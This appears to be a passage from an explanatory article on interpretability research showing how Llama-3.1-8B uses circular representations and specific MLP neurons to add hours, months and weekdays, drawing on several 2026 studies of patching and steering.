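The neurons also show how Llama's gated MLPs might compute the products needed to add angles. At least on the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons each multiply a function that depends mainly on the starting hour by one that depends mainly on the offset. For example, in one neuron with period 5, the first function responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the second to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on.

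Each neuron pushes the vector in a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the inputs. No single neuron gives the sum's position on a circle, but the pushes from neurons with the same period add up to roughly the right angle. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined pushes point to 22 on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. This is close to the Clock algorithm, although Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons carry out its trigonometric identities.

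Two of the 28 neurons deal with parity. Switching off just those two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity. A circle of period 2 therefore helps the model tell adjacent months apart, even though "odd" and "even" mean little in a calendar.

The shared neurons still matter for weekdays, but how the model turns a day into a number is much less clear than it is for months. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from weekday questions into additions, the answers were 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering, and they don't claim to understand the one the model uses.

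Goodfire attributes the sharing to a network's limited number of parameters, which favors using the same ones for related tasks. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The model also does badly when asked directly for a sum mod 7, 12 or 24, so it has little skill at modular arithmetic to draw on.

### What the concept's own circle does

In Llama-3.1-8B, the months have a circle with the right symmetry, but the model seems to do most of the adding on circles it uses for decimal numbers. Finding a circle that matches a concept therefore doesn't show that the model calculates on it. The evidence comes from one model and questions that count forwards, so the results may differ for other models or for questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July".

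The months' own circle becomes important again near the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a closed curve through the average vectors for each answer at layer 28 of the same model. When they moved a vector along this curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. For questions about people's ages, the same method gave an open curve, as expected for numbers that don't wrap around.

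The model has to turn 14 into February between layers 18 and 28, but Feucht and colleagues did not study how. The remainder mod 12 can't be read from the decimal circles one at a time, because 12 is a multiple of 3 and none of the circles' periods is a multiple of 3. Later layers therefore need to combine several circles to identify the sum. The month questions have only 35 possible sums, so a table of answers would be enough. Such a table might be less reliable for the larger sums, which come up less often in everyday text.

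Even near the input, the circle may represent time less continuously than it appears to. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday's vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

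When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the effect comes from the weekday words among the possible outputs, but a weaker effect remained when they excluded those words.

Z/7 requires only seven separate states, since the group contains no half-days. The symmetry is still only approximate, because neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, while exact seven-fold symmetry would put them all 51.4 degrees apart. The result also complicates testing for rotation by turning a number's period-10 circle through half a step. If last digits behave like weekdays, the model might treat the halfway point as one of the two nearest digits even if it adds by rotation.
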